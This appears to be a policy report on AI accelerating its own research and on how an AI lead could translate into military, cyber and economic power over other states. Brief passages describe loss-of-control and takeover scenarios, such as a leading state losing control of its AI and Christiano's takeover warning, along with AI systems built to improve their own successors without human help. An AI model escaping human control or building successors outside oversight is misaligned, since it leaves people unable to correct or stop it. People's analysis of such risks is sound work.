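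Both companies chose what to measure and what to publish, and both used AI to judge whether AI had succeeded. They benefit commercially from looking advanced, and Anthropic is about to sell shares to the public. But they have also drawn unwelcome conclusions from the same trend. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, at the same time published a warning about the dangers and called for a slowdown.

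### An outside investigation at Anthropic

METR's investigation was the first detailed check by outsiders. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the researchers had access to data on training and compute, the results of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. They estimated that the speed-up on well-defined tasks was plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times, a wider range than the interval around the 1.9-fold figure from Anthropic's index.

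Estimates of how much AI was speeding up its own development had been rising for weeks. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical report that accompanies a new model) and at about 1.7 times in a later card. METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. Earlier in the year, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic was possibly driving an acceleration but that it was too early to tell.

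METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, so software progress must have sped up, and by more than the models' overall progress did. If training compute kept growing four- or fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, and software efficiency used to triple each year, software would have had to improve about three times as fast as before to make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. This estimate is rough because Anthropic's own compute may have grown at a different rate.

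METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI would be running at about 1.2 times the old rate, and AI is making progress roughly 60% faster than that.

This is far below the estimates in informal polls of Anthropic employees, who said the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and individual productivity is not the same as the company's. Both figures could still be roughly right, since a twelvefold speed-up on about 40% of the work, with no gain on the rest, would make the work as a whole about 60% faster.

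The investigation also found that most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant. Fully autonomous contributions are still minor, which fits the earlier calculation that handing 26% of the work to AI could not by itself speed up progress by more than 35%. However, The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role.

The result is best treated as provisional, because the index METR used covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

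Anthropic's redactions are a more serious problem because they prevent outsiders from checking how METR arrived at the 80%. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them by arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap for going faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean the public has to take the strongest evidence for AI-assisted research on trust.

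### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can get faster even while each further improvement takes more work. The paper therefore sets a stricter test than faster progress alone. An AI system must help build a successor that needs less work to achieve the next improvement of similar size, or that makes more progress with the same resources. That successor must then do the same, as must each later one.

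A single year of faster progress is not enough to pass this test. Suppose AI multiplies research effort by four and then gets no better at research, while other research effort keeps tripling every year. With λ and β both at 0.5, software progress at first doubles in speed. But faster progress makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so the pace falls to 1.4 times the old rate after one year and 1.2 times after two. Anthropic's speed-up is larger than this, but it is only about a year old. A second and third year at the higher rate would be much better evidence than the first.

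The formula that Cunningham and colleagues use implies that the loop sustains itself only if each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity by at least 15%. The ratio λ/β is about 1 in their calibration, so the result depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research. A 1% rise in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a one-point gain takes a rise of about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself.

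Their estimate of the actual gain, 9% per point, comes from comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and came out when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. They assume that AI now makes researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, and spread that gain over the 16 points. The loop would need to be a little less than twice as strong.

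Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger. Much of the difference between this estimate and Cunningham and colleagues' could come from how much AI helps researchers. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. With those figures in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, each point adds only 2% to 4%, and the loop would have to be 3.5 to 7 times stronger.

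The highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite has software efficiency growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. At that rate, the required gain drops to about 7% a point, and their figure of 9% would be enough. They also expect the gain per point to be rising. Judging by these numbers, the loop was probably too weak through mid-2026, though the margin is uncertain.

### Believers and sceptics

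Transformer quotes Jack Clark, another of Anthropic's co-founders, as writing that "the takeoff towards fully automated AI R&D is happening". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried enough in September to call for the industry to slow down. The sceptics mostly accept that AI is helping with AI development. Naam expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion.

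*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published on Noahpinion, summarizes the arguments on both sides. Naam takes OpenAI's data to suggest that AI can automate only short stretches of research, and he also points to diminishing returns. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress has required more resources than the last, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam also argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. METR's report has since weakened that claim, at least for Anthropic, but it does not weaken the argument from diminishing returns.

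The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, because in both a persistent worker with broad knowledge can find many results that others have overlooked. In mathematics, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving a famous open problem within about three years, and he expects the same kind of jump in AI research.

The comparison is weakest in checking results. Once a proof is written in a formal language, a computer can verify it with little computation. An idea that improves a small AI model may fail on a large one, and finding out takes a lot of compute. For example, Anthropic's agents produced an impressive result on supervision that did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Patel may still be right about the many parts of AI research that are quick to test, such as making training code faster. The effect on overall progress then depends on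 how much of the research is quick to test.

Anthropic argues that most AI research is routine work. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, finding what breaks and fixing it. On this view, AI can speed up progress a great deal without producing brilliant ideas. That seems right for AI-assisted research, but it doesn't settle whether the process can sustain itself. If routine improvements become scarce faster than AI gets better at finding them, even a laboratory that excels at routine work will slow down until someone has the next big idea.

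The remaining dispute is about judgement. Anthropic suspects that AI will eventually acquire research taste, just as it learned to explain jokes. The models' improvement from 51% to 64% on picking the next step is some evidence for this, but their poor record in cases where the human had chosen well shows that they still need to improve a lot.

### What forecasters expect, and of what

Forecasts of a takeoff often sound as if they conflict when they are about different events.

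| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's panel, August 2025 | Effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029 | 20% (median expert), 8% (median superforecaster) |
| Jack Clark, May 2026 | By the end of 2028, an AI system exists that could build its own successor without human help | 60% |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision by March 2028 | Company goal, with no probability |
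| thezvi, after METR's report | In 2027, a superintelligence exists that can fully automate AI research | Below 50%, but not far below |

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Cunningham and colleagues report the figures from METR's panel and from Clark. The last row is from thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, which also reports that the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier after METR's report. Paul Christiano went further, warning that AI systems could take over within six to 12 months.

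None of the four events in the table is self-sustaining acceleration. Effective compute could grow three times as fast because investors spent far more on chips. An AI system could build its own successor and still find each generation harder to improve than the last. Under OpenAI's goal, people would still be in charge of the research. A government could see several of these forecasts come true and still not know whether AI progress would continue if spending levelled off.

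Recent experience is a reason not to rely too heavily on the cautious forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to thezvi, while METR estimates a factor of about 2 for Anthropic. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in that finding, and Infobae reports that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

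Companies could quickly narrow the uncertainty by publishing the data Cunningham and colleagues ask for: how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. For now, the evidence supports the two weaker senses in which a takeoff is under way. Measured progress has been faster since 2024, and AI does a real share of the research at Anthropic and OpenAI, though only Anthropic has let outsiders estimate how much difference it makes. Nobody has shown that the acceleration sustains itself. The best public estimate is that it was not self-sustaining through mid-2026, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out self-sustaining acceleration in 2027.

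## How would a lead in AI become power over other states?

A state with better AI than its rivals gains power over them only if it turns that lead into something they fear or need, such as stronger weapons, successful cyberattacks or far greater economic output. It must also do so before they catch up or intervene. Some writers expect the leading state to end up with a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a move "from anarchy to hierarchy", in which states that now answer to no higher authority would have to answer to one of them.

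### Four premises

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, trace the case for dominance through the writings of the people who make it. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

- Once AI does most AI research, faster progress widens the leader's lead.
- Rivals cannot copy the leader's AI.
- The lead converts into weapons, cyber operations and economic output.
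- Rivals cannot stop the leader in time.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, finds it plausible that a lead of "mere months could be decisive". He and others expect the leading state's AI to design missile defences that blunt a rival's nuclear weapons, cyberattacks that disable the rival's ability to retaliate, huge swarms of drones, and factories that run without people.

In a pitch deck reported on by TechCrunch, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. So far Anthropic and OpenAI have kept trading places at the top of Epoch AI's index, though the two may still pull away from everyone else.

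The argument holds only if all four premises are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, there would be a 24% chance that all four were true. But they aren't independent, because a faster takeoff makes all of them more likely by leaving rivals less time to copy the technology, adapt to it or intervene.

### What a few months' lead is worth

Suppose that capability doubles every *T* months, and that a rival reaches each level *L* months after the leader. The leader's edge is then:

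Edge = 2^(*L* / *T*)

| Lag | Edge if capability doubles every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 4 months | 1.5 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 2 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |

A rival four months behind is in a much worse position when progress is fast, even if the gap never widens. METR and others have found doubling times of roughly seven and four months for AI time horizons. A doubling time of one month would be far faster than any yet measured.

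The table assumes a constant lag. If AI speeds up the leader's research and the rival has nothing similar, the lag also grows. Suppose both double their capability every seven months, with the rival four months behind. If the leader then starts doubling every four months, after a year its capability will have gone from 1.5 times the rival's to 3.6 times. The rival would then need 13 months at its own pace to reach the leader's level at that point.

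These figures don't measure how much more military power one state has than another. They depend on the scale used. By Naam's rule of thumb, a model with twice the time horizon of another scores only about 3% higher on the Epoch index. Military power also depends on equipment, and doubling the time horizon of a navy's AI doesn't give it more ships.

The military effect of better AI can also jump when a capability passes a threshold. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of planning. Suppose a move looks attractive but leads to a bad outcome ten steps later. A planner who can look nine steps ahead would fall into the trap, while one who can look eleven steps ahead could set it. A small advantage that crosses such a threshold could decide a campaign, while a much larger one that doesn't might make no difference.

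### Can rivals copy the leader?

Measured lags behind the leading AI models have been short. In estimates from late 2025 and early 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of about three months behind the best models of any kind. It put Chinese models an average of seven months behind American ones since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The two averages can differ, even though many of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, because American companies published some of the strongest ones earlier in the period. Pruet and colleagues also write that only a few countries produce frontier models but many groups are "not far behind".

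These estimates probably understate the leader's advantage, because they compare only released models. If an American company used its best model internally for three months before releasing it, a measured lag of seven months would actually be ten. With capability doubling every four months, the leader's advantage would rise from 3.4 times to 5.7 times.

One way to catch up is distillation, in which the follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. But it requires access to the stronger model, so a leader can slow it down by blocking suspicious accounts, hiding the model's reasoning or keeping the model to itself. Distillation therefore works best while companies are competing for customers, and a government could make it much harder by deciding that its best AI is too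 valuable to sell.

A state could steal a model that the leader refused to sell. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would have the same model as the leader on the day of the theft, but if it then made no progress while the leader kept doubling every four months, the leader would be eight times ahead after a year.

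But a stolen model that can do AI research would help the thief improve it. Compute would then be the limit. On Segal's figures for May 2025, the United States had about five times China's GPU cluster performance, so China could have run roughly a fifth as many copies. Theft could erase a lead in software, at least for a while, without reducing a lead in hardware. The second premise is weak as long as models are on sale and security is imperfect, and becomes stronger if a state keeps others from getting both its models and its chips.

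### A race with three endings

Amadori and his co-authors, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, turn the argument into a model of how states would behave in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025). It assumes that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development. As AI automates the main bottlenecks in AI research, whoever has the best AI researcher improves fastest. The superpowers see this and race, and the race has three possible endings:

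- One superpower wins and dominates everyone else permanently.
- The leader loses control of its AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its power over events.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme, which starts a war between major powers.

The third ending depends on whether the laggard realises that it has one last chance to act. It will if progress is easy to predict or the leader fails to hide how far it has got. A middle power has very little influence over any of this. Its security depends on a superpower winning without a war, keeping control of its AI and then choosing to respect the middle power's sovereignty.

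The whole model depends on the assumption that one factor, the skill of a state's best AI at AI research, drives every strategically important capability, so that factories, geography, alliances and existing weapons count for little. If that is true, the three endings follow fairly naturally. But this assumption is the point in dispute, so the model shows what the dominance argument implies without independently supporting it. The paper is much less definite about what happens if AI progress levels off early, though it still predicts problems, including new weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence and a loss of diplomatic leverage for middle powers as foreign companies automate their economies.

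Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out the conditions under which superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to leap forward extremely fast, because rivals could match a gradual improvement with their own programmes. The new AI would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. They add that rivals who saw the advantage coming could interfere before it arrived. Rivals would have more reason to do so the more convinced they were that the leader would soon dominate.

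The strength of that reason depends on how suddenly the benefits arrive. When AI improves gradually, Pruet and colleagues explain, the weaker side has more to lose from attacking than from waiting. When a small lead can quickly become decisive, waiting may look worse. Nobody knows in advance which case applies, so a mistaken belief could start a war over an advantage that would never have materialised. By contrast, Sarah Kreps argues in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

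### From better software to military strength

How quickly AI becomes military strength depends on what else the state needs. Cyber operations need the least because their tools are software, although an attacker still has to get into the target's network and stay there undetected. AI can also quickly start helping analysts with the satellite images and intercepted signals a state already collects. New hardware takes far longer. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the US Navy began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade.

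Organisations are also slow to absorb AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. He compared a military unprepared for AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalise this point in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the adoption of those products across society. Adoption can take decades, because people have to change their work, laws and habits, and because users rightly demand evidence before trusting AI with dangerous tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that AI could slow science down if better predictions from a wrong theory kept researchers attached to it for longer.

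Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, applies a similar idea to the rise and fall of great powers. He argues that the states that gain most from a general-purpose technology are those that spread it most widely through their economies, whoever invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States gained more from machine tools and mechanical engineering because it had trained many people to use them. Katzke and Futerman draw on Ding's work with Allan Dafoe to argue that if AI spreads like electricity, other states can probably stay close to military parity. This would benefit a middle power with capable engineers and firms, provided it could still buy the AI.

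Those who expect a rapid industrial expansion reply that earlier technologies relied on people to install them, whereas AI could plan a new factory, write its software, train its staff and eventually control the robots that build the next one. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a version of this argument that does not depend on better robots. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, because so much of the price goes to design, testing and paperwork.

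The accounts Pimpale cites for two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, support a smaller saving. Research and development made up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales about another fifth. Production took the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI made everything except production free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become 68% to 80% cheaper.

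That is possible, because suppliers' prices also include intellectual labour. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But the savings would have to reach suppliers throughout the industry, including those that make metals, fuel and chips, and each would need time to change its methods.

The most extreme economic forecast comes from Forethought, a research organisation, which raises the possibility that the United States could produce 99% of world output after superintelligence. It produces about a quarter now. To reach 99%, its output would have to double about eight times relative to everyone else's. That would take about eight years if each relative doubling took one year, and about 25 years if each took three. Robots that build more robots might make yearly doublings possible, but no large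 economy has ever grown that fast.

The same essay gives a reason to expect a less lopsided outcome. AI creates economic value only when combined with factories, physical labour, specialist knowledge and established business relationships, and most of these are outside the United States. If several AI companies also compete on price, much of the gain will go to their customers. A German machine maker might then profit more from American AI than the company that sells it does. This argument fails if robots and new American factories replace foreign factories, or if the machine maker loses access to the AI.

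Economic dominance also has limits as a means of coercion. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic output, yet have had little success in making it do what they want on the issues it cares about most. Unlike most middle powers, however, North Korea has nuclear weapons.

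### The American nuclear monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly is the nearest thing to a historical test. It lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. It did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin for almost a year.

The United States never used its nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy attributes this to political and moral restraint. American leaders doubted that the public would accept a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or to look like the aggressor to the world. He adds that overwhelming technological superiority did not bring the United States victory in Vietnam or against the Taliban.

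The American nuclear monopoly also had material limits. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by advancing into Western Europe. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had passed on so much of the American design that the first Soviet bomb closely copied it. The second premise therefore failed, because the Soviet Union copied the weapon, and the third largely failed, because the scientific lead did not quickly become a usable arsenal.

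The comparison with the nuclear monopoly is weaker on the first premise, because a bomb does not help to design a better bomb and the monopoly did not widen by itself. AI would also give its owner more options. A nuclear weapon is useful mainly for threatening mass killing, which leaders are reluctant to do. A state with a large lead in AI could disrupt a ministry's computers for a day, offer a cure in exchange for a treaty, or quietly influence an election. The nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a technological lead doesn't automatically bring political control, but much weaker evidence that a lasting and more flexible lead would go unused.

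### Could AI expose nuclear forces?

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, known as a second-strike capability. As long as a rival keeps this capability, even a very advanced state has reason to hold back. An attacker could try to remove it by finding and destroying all the rival's weapons, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the rival launches.

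A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows how much certainty matters:

*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*) · *D*) / *π*

Here *V** is the smallest gain that would make a first strike worthwhile, *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the victim, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the fixed cost of acting. If *I* is negligible, an attacker who is 90% sure of success needs a gain worth at least a ninth of the damage it risks. At 99%, it needs only a ninety-ninth. AI that improves the odds from 90% to 99% would therefore make a first strike worthwhile for a gain one-eleventh as large. Leaders may not calculate like this when the damage includes their own cities.

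Submarines are the hardest weapons to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and navies build them to be as quiet as possible. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues from many sensors, including sonar, instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and satellite radar that may pick up a moving submarine's slight wake. Pimpale imagines a dense network of radar satellites, and other satellites that shine lasers into the sea and can detect submarines to a depth of 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow each submarine once a satellite had found it. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar network in 2028.

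The balance could change quickly. In an example from Pruet and colleagues, if AI sped up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030, the field would make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol. Nobody knows whether AI can speed up a whole field of science by that much. AI is starting to help search for materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures, which would make magnetic sensors easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

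Defenders have simpler remedies. A navy can jam sensors, tamper with them or play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. Owners of truck-mounted missiles can cover roads with netting and build dummy launchers. Nuclear weapons also don't need advanced electronics. According to Lawfare, the first nuclear bombs contained no computing equipment. A state can therefore fall well behind in AI and still protect its deterrent, if it acts in time. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

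An attacker would also find missile defence difficult. The United States is considering a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's. Pimpale argues that AI could change the economics. In his example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, which puts the defender at a disadvantage. He then supposes that the interceptor's price falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. However, he forecasts only a tenfold fall, which would make the two prices equal.

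Attacks on command systems are the most uncertain of the three. AI may well find flaws in the computers that carry nuclear orders, but an attacker can't safely test an exploit on the real network, and some command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground.

AI seems more likely to make nuclear forces harder to protect than to make a disarming strike safe, unless an advance comes faster than defenders can respond. Winter-Levy warns that other states might not see a breakthrough in analysing existing intelligence, whereas thousands of new satellites or sensors would give them years of warning. Fear could do damage even without a breakthrough. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that states worried about losing their weapons will keep them closer to launch and take ambiguous warnings more seriously.

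### What this means for Britain and France

Britain's and France's nuclear forces are more vulnerable than those of the larger nuclear powers. Each country has four missile submarines and usually keeps just one at sea. Neither has nuclear missiles on trucks. Britain has no other nuclear weapons of its own, and France has only a modest force of nuclear-armed aircraft, whose bases are known.

If an attacker has a 95% chance of finding any given submarine, and the chances are independent, it will find all ten of a victim's submarines at sea only 60% of the time. By the formula above, the gain needed to justify a strike against a single submarine would be about one-thirteenth as large as against ten, and smaller still if that submarine could do less damage in reply. Assuming independence may overstate the larger fleet's safety, because a method that exposes one submarine may expose all those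 of the same design. Even so, a small force has little protection against a single unexpected technical advance.

Geography also makes British and French submarines easier to track. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The British and French submarine fleets each leave from one well-known base, so an opponent whose drones could detect a submarine near the coast and follow it would not have to search the whole Atlantic.

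Missile defence also threatens a small nuclear force more than a large one. In 2010 Britain limited each patrol to eight missiles and 40 warheads, although it has kept the numbers secret since 2021. The proposed American system might come much closer to stopping a salvo of that size than to stopping Russia's arsenal. If Russia or China acquired a similar system, British retaliation would become less certain even if the submarine stayed hidden.

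Cutting communications would be less effective. Each British submarine carries a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the country. The instructions may be to retaliate, so an attacker who cut the submarine off from London could not be sure of preventing a launch.

Both governments could respond without frontier AI of their own. They could send out a second submarine in a crisis, invest in decoys, guard the waters near their bases and watch for new sensor networks. A second submarine helps most while detection is still unreliable. If the attacker has a 50% chance of finding each submarine, its chance of finding both is 25%, but that rises to about 90% if its chance of finding each is 95%.

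It also matters which state leads. If the United States led, it would be unlikely to attack Britain, but Britain draws its Trident missiles from a stock in the United States, so its deterrent offers little independence from Washington. A lead that let China or Russia find British and American submarines would threaten both countries directly. For states such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, which rely on American nuclear protection, an American lead might make that protection more credible, because Washington would risk less damage by defending them. A Chinese lead would make it less credible.

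The two navies have little time because their submarines stay in service for so long. Britain expects its next class, the Dreadnought, to enter service in the early 2030s and serve for decades, so designers have had to choose its hull and machinery without knowing what AI will be able to detect in 2050.

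## Has AI already shifted power between states?

AI has given states new capabilities, and some states have used them, but nobody has shown that one state got its way over another because its AI was better. A controlled test can show that a capability exists, but showing that a state has used it requires an official statement, a leak or the victim's records. It is hardest to show that AI changed an outcome, because that requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. An air force that uses AI in a war it would have won anyway may win faster, but the AI has not changed which side was stronger.

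### Cyber operations

The evidence for a new capability is strongest in cyber operations. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely. The institute estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

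A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be chance. But the newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, focused on industrial control systems, which it did in three of ten attempts.

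Neither simulation had anyone defending the network, and neither penalized the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. Detection can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times unnoticed has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, but only a 30% chance if defenders shut the attacker out after the first failure. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it has access to them.

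Hackers working for a state had probably used a weaker model in a real operation months earlier. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude for 80% to 90% of the work in attacking about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

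At that rate, the same number of hackers could take on five to ten times as many targets, though they might not learn five to ten times as much. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret, so people still had to check its work.

The campaign is good evidence that a state used AI, but weak evidence that it gained an advantage over another state. Anthropic's announcement did not name the victims or say how the group used the stolen data, and the account comes from the company whose product the hackers abused. The group was apparently working for China with an American model, so a state's lead in AI may also help its rivals. But because the model was American, an American company could discover the operation and ban the accounts.

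### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but in April 2026 it began giving selected organisations access so that they could repair important software first. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

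Anthropic's figures for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, are more detailed and less encouraging. Mythos Preview identified 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Security firms and Anthropic carefully checked 1,752 of them and found that 91% were genuine and 62% were both genuine and serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting because they could not keep up.

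The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. He also objects that almost none of the flaws have a patch and that Anthropic has withheld the details. AISI's tests don't settle his first point, because they measured the ability to take over a simulated network, which is a different skill from finding unknown flaws in well-maintained software. Mozilla's comparison doesn't settle it either, because it involved two different versions of Firefox.

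Patches are scarce partly because many maintainers received Anthropic's reports only recently, and they normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Secrecy protects users until the patches arrive, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the figure of 10,000.

How fast defenders can patch will largely determine who gains more from such models. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker's model finds ten of them at random. If defenders have already fixed 80 of the 100, there is still a 90% chance that at least one of the attacker's ten is open. If they have fixed 99, the chance drops to 10%. Defenders therefore get most of the benefit of patching only once they have fixed nearly all the flaws. In Anthropic's figures for open-source software, defenders had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them.

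In the long run, defenders have an advantage because a fix protects everyone who installs it. In the meantime, it matters who gets Mythos Preview first. A government outside Anthropic's programme benefits when Mozilla repairs Firefox, but it cannot use the model to check software that only its own ministries run. Anthropic planned to extend access to the United States and allied governments, and expected other companies to build similar models soon.

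### Frontier AI in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. American officials have confirmed that AI helped, but have said little about which systems did what. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign, said AI tools reduced some work from hours or days to seconds. He named no system and said that people would always make the final decision to strike. The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reports that he told journalists at a later briefing that his teams used AI "every single day".

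Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) recounts how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the Maven Smart System at a conference held by its maker, the software company Palantir. Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to carry out the strike.

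Maven is not a frontier model, and most public information about Claude's role in it comes from unnamed sources and commentators. OODA Loop relays a press report in which people familiar with the system said the military used Maven with Claude to find and prioritise 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets and rank them by importance.

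Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues instead that Claude is an add-on that Maven could do without. The parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage predate large language models, and Claude seems to help operators coordinate the other components without directly recommending targets. No official account confirms either description. If Defense One is correct, much of what commentators call the first war with frontier AI depended on older software.

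RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from a British defence institute, notes that the United States had never carried out precision strikes as fast as it did in this war, and argues that AI made the pace possible. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. If the reported figure of 1,000 targets on the first day is right, the average afterwards was about 325 a day. Planners had probably prepared many of the opening targets before the war, so its fastest day may owe more to that preparation than to AI.

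Speed could also have made mistakes more likely. On the first day, an American missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base, and American intelligence had not recorded that it had become a school. Klare considers AI's role unclear. He reports a preliminary military assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he also cites officials who thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause. Defense One infers that the military was choosing targets faster than it could verify them.

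Investigators may never be able to count such errors reliably. When the monitoring group Airwars asked about a different strike that had killed a civilian, US Central Command said it had no way of knowing whether AI had helped select the target.

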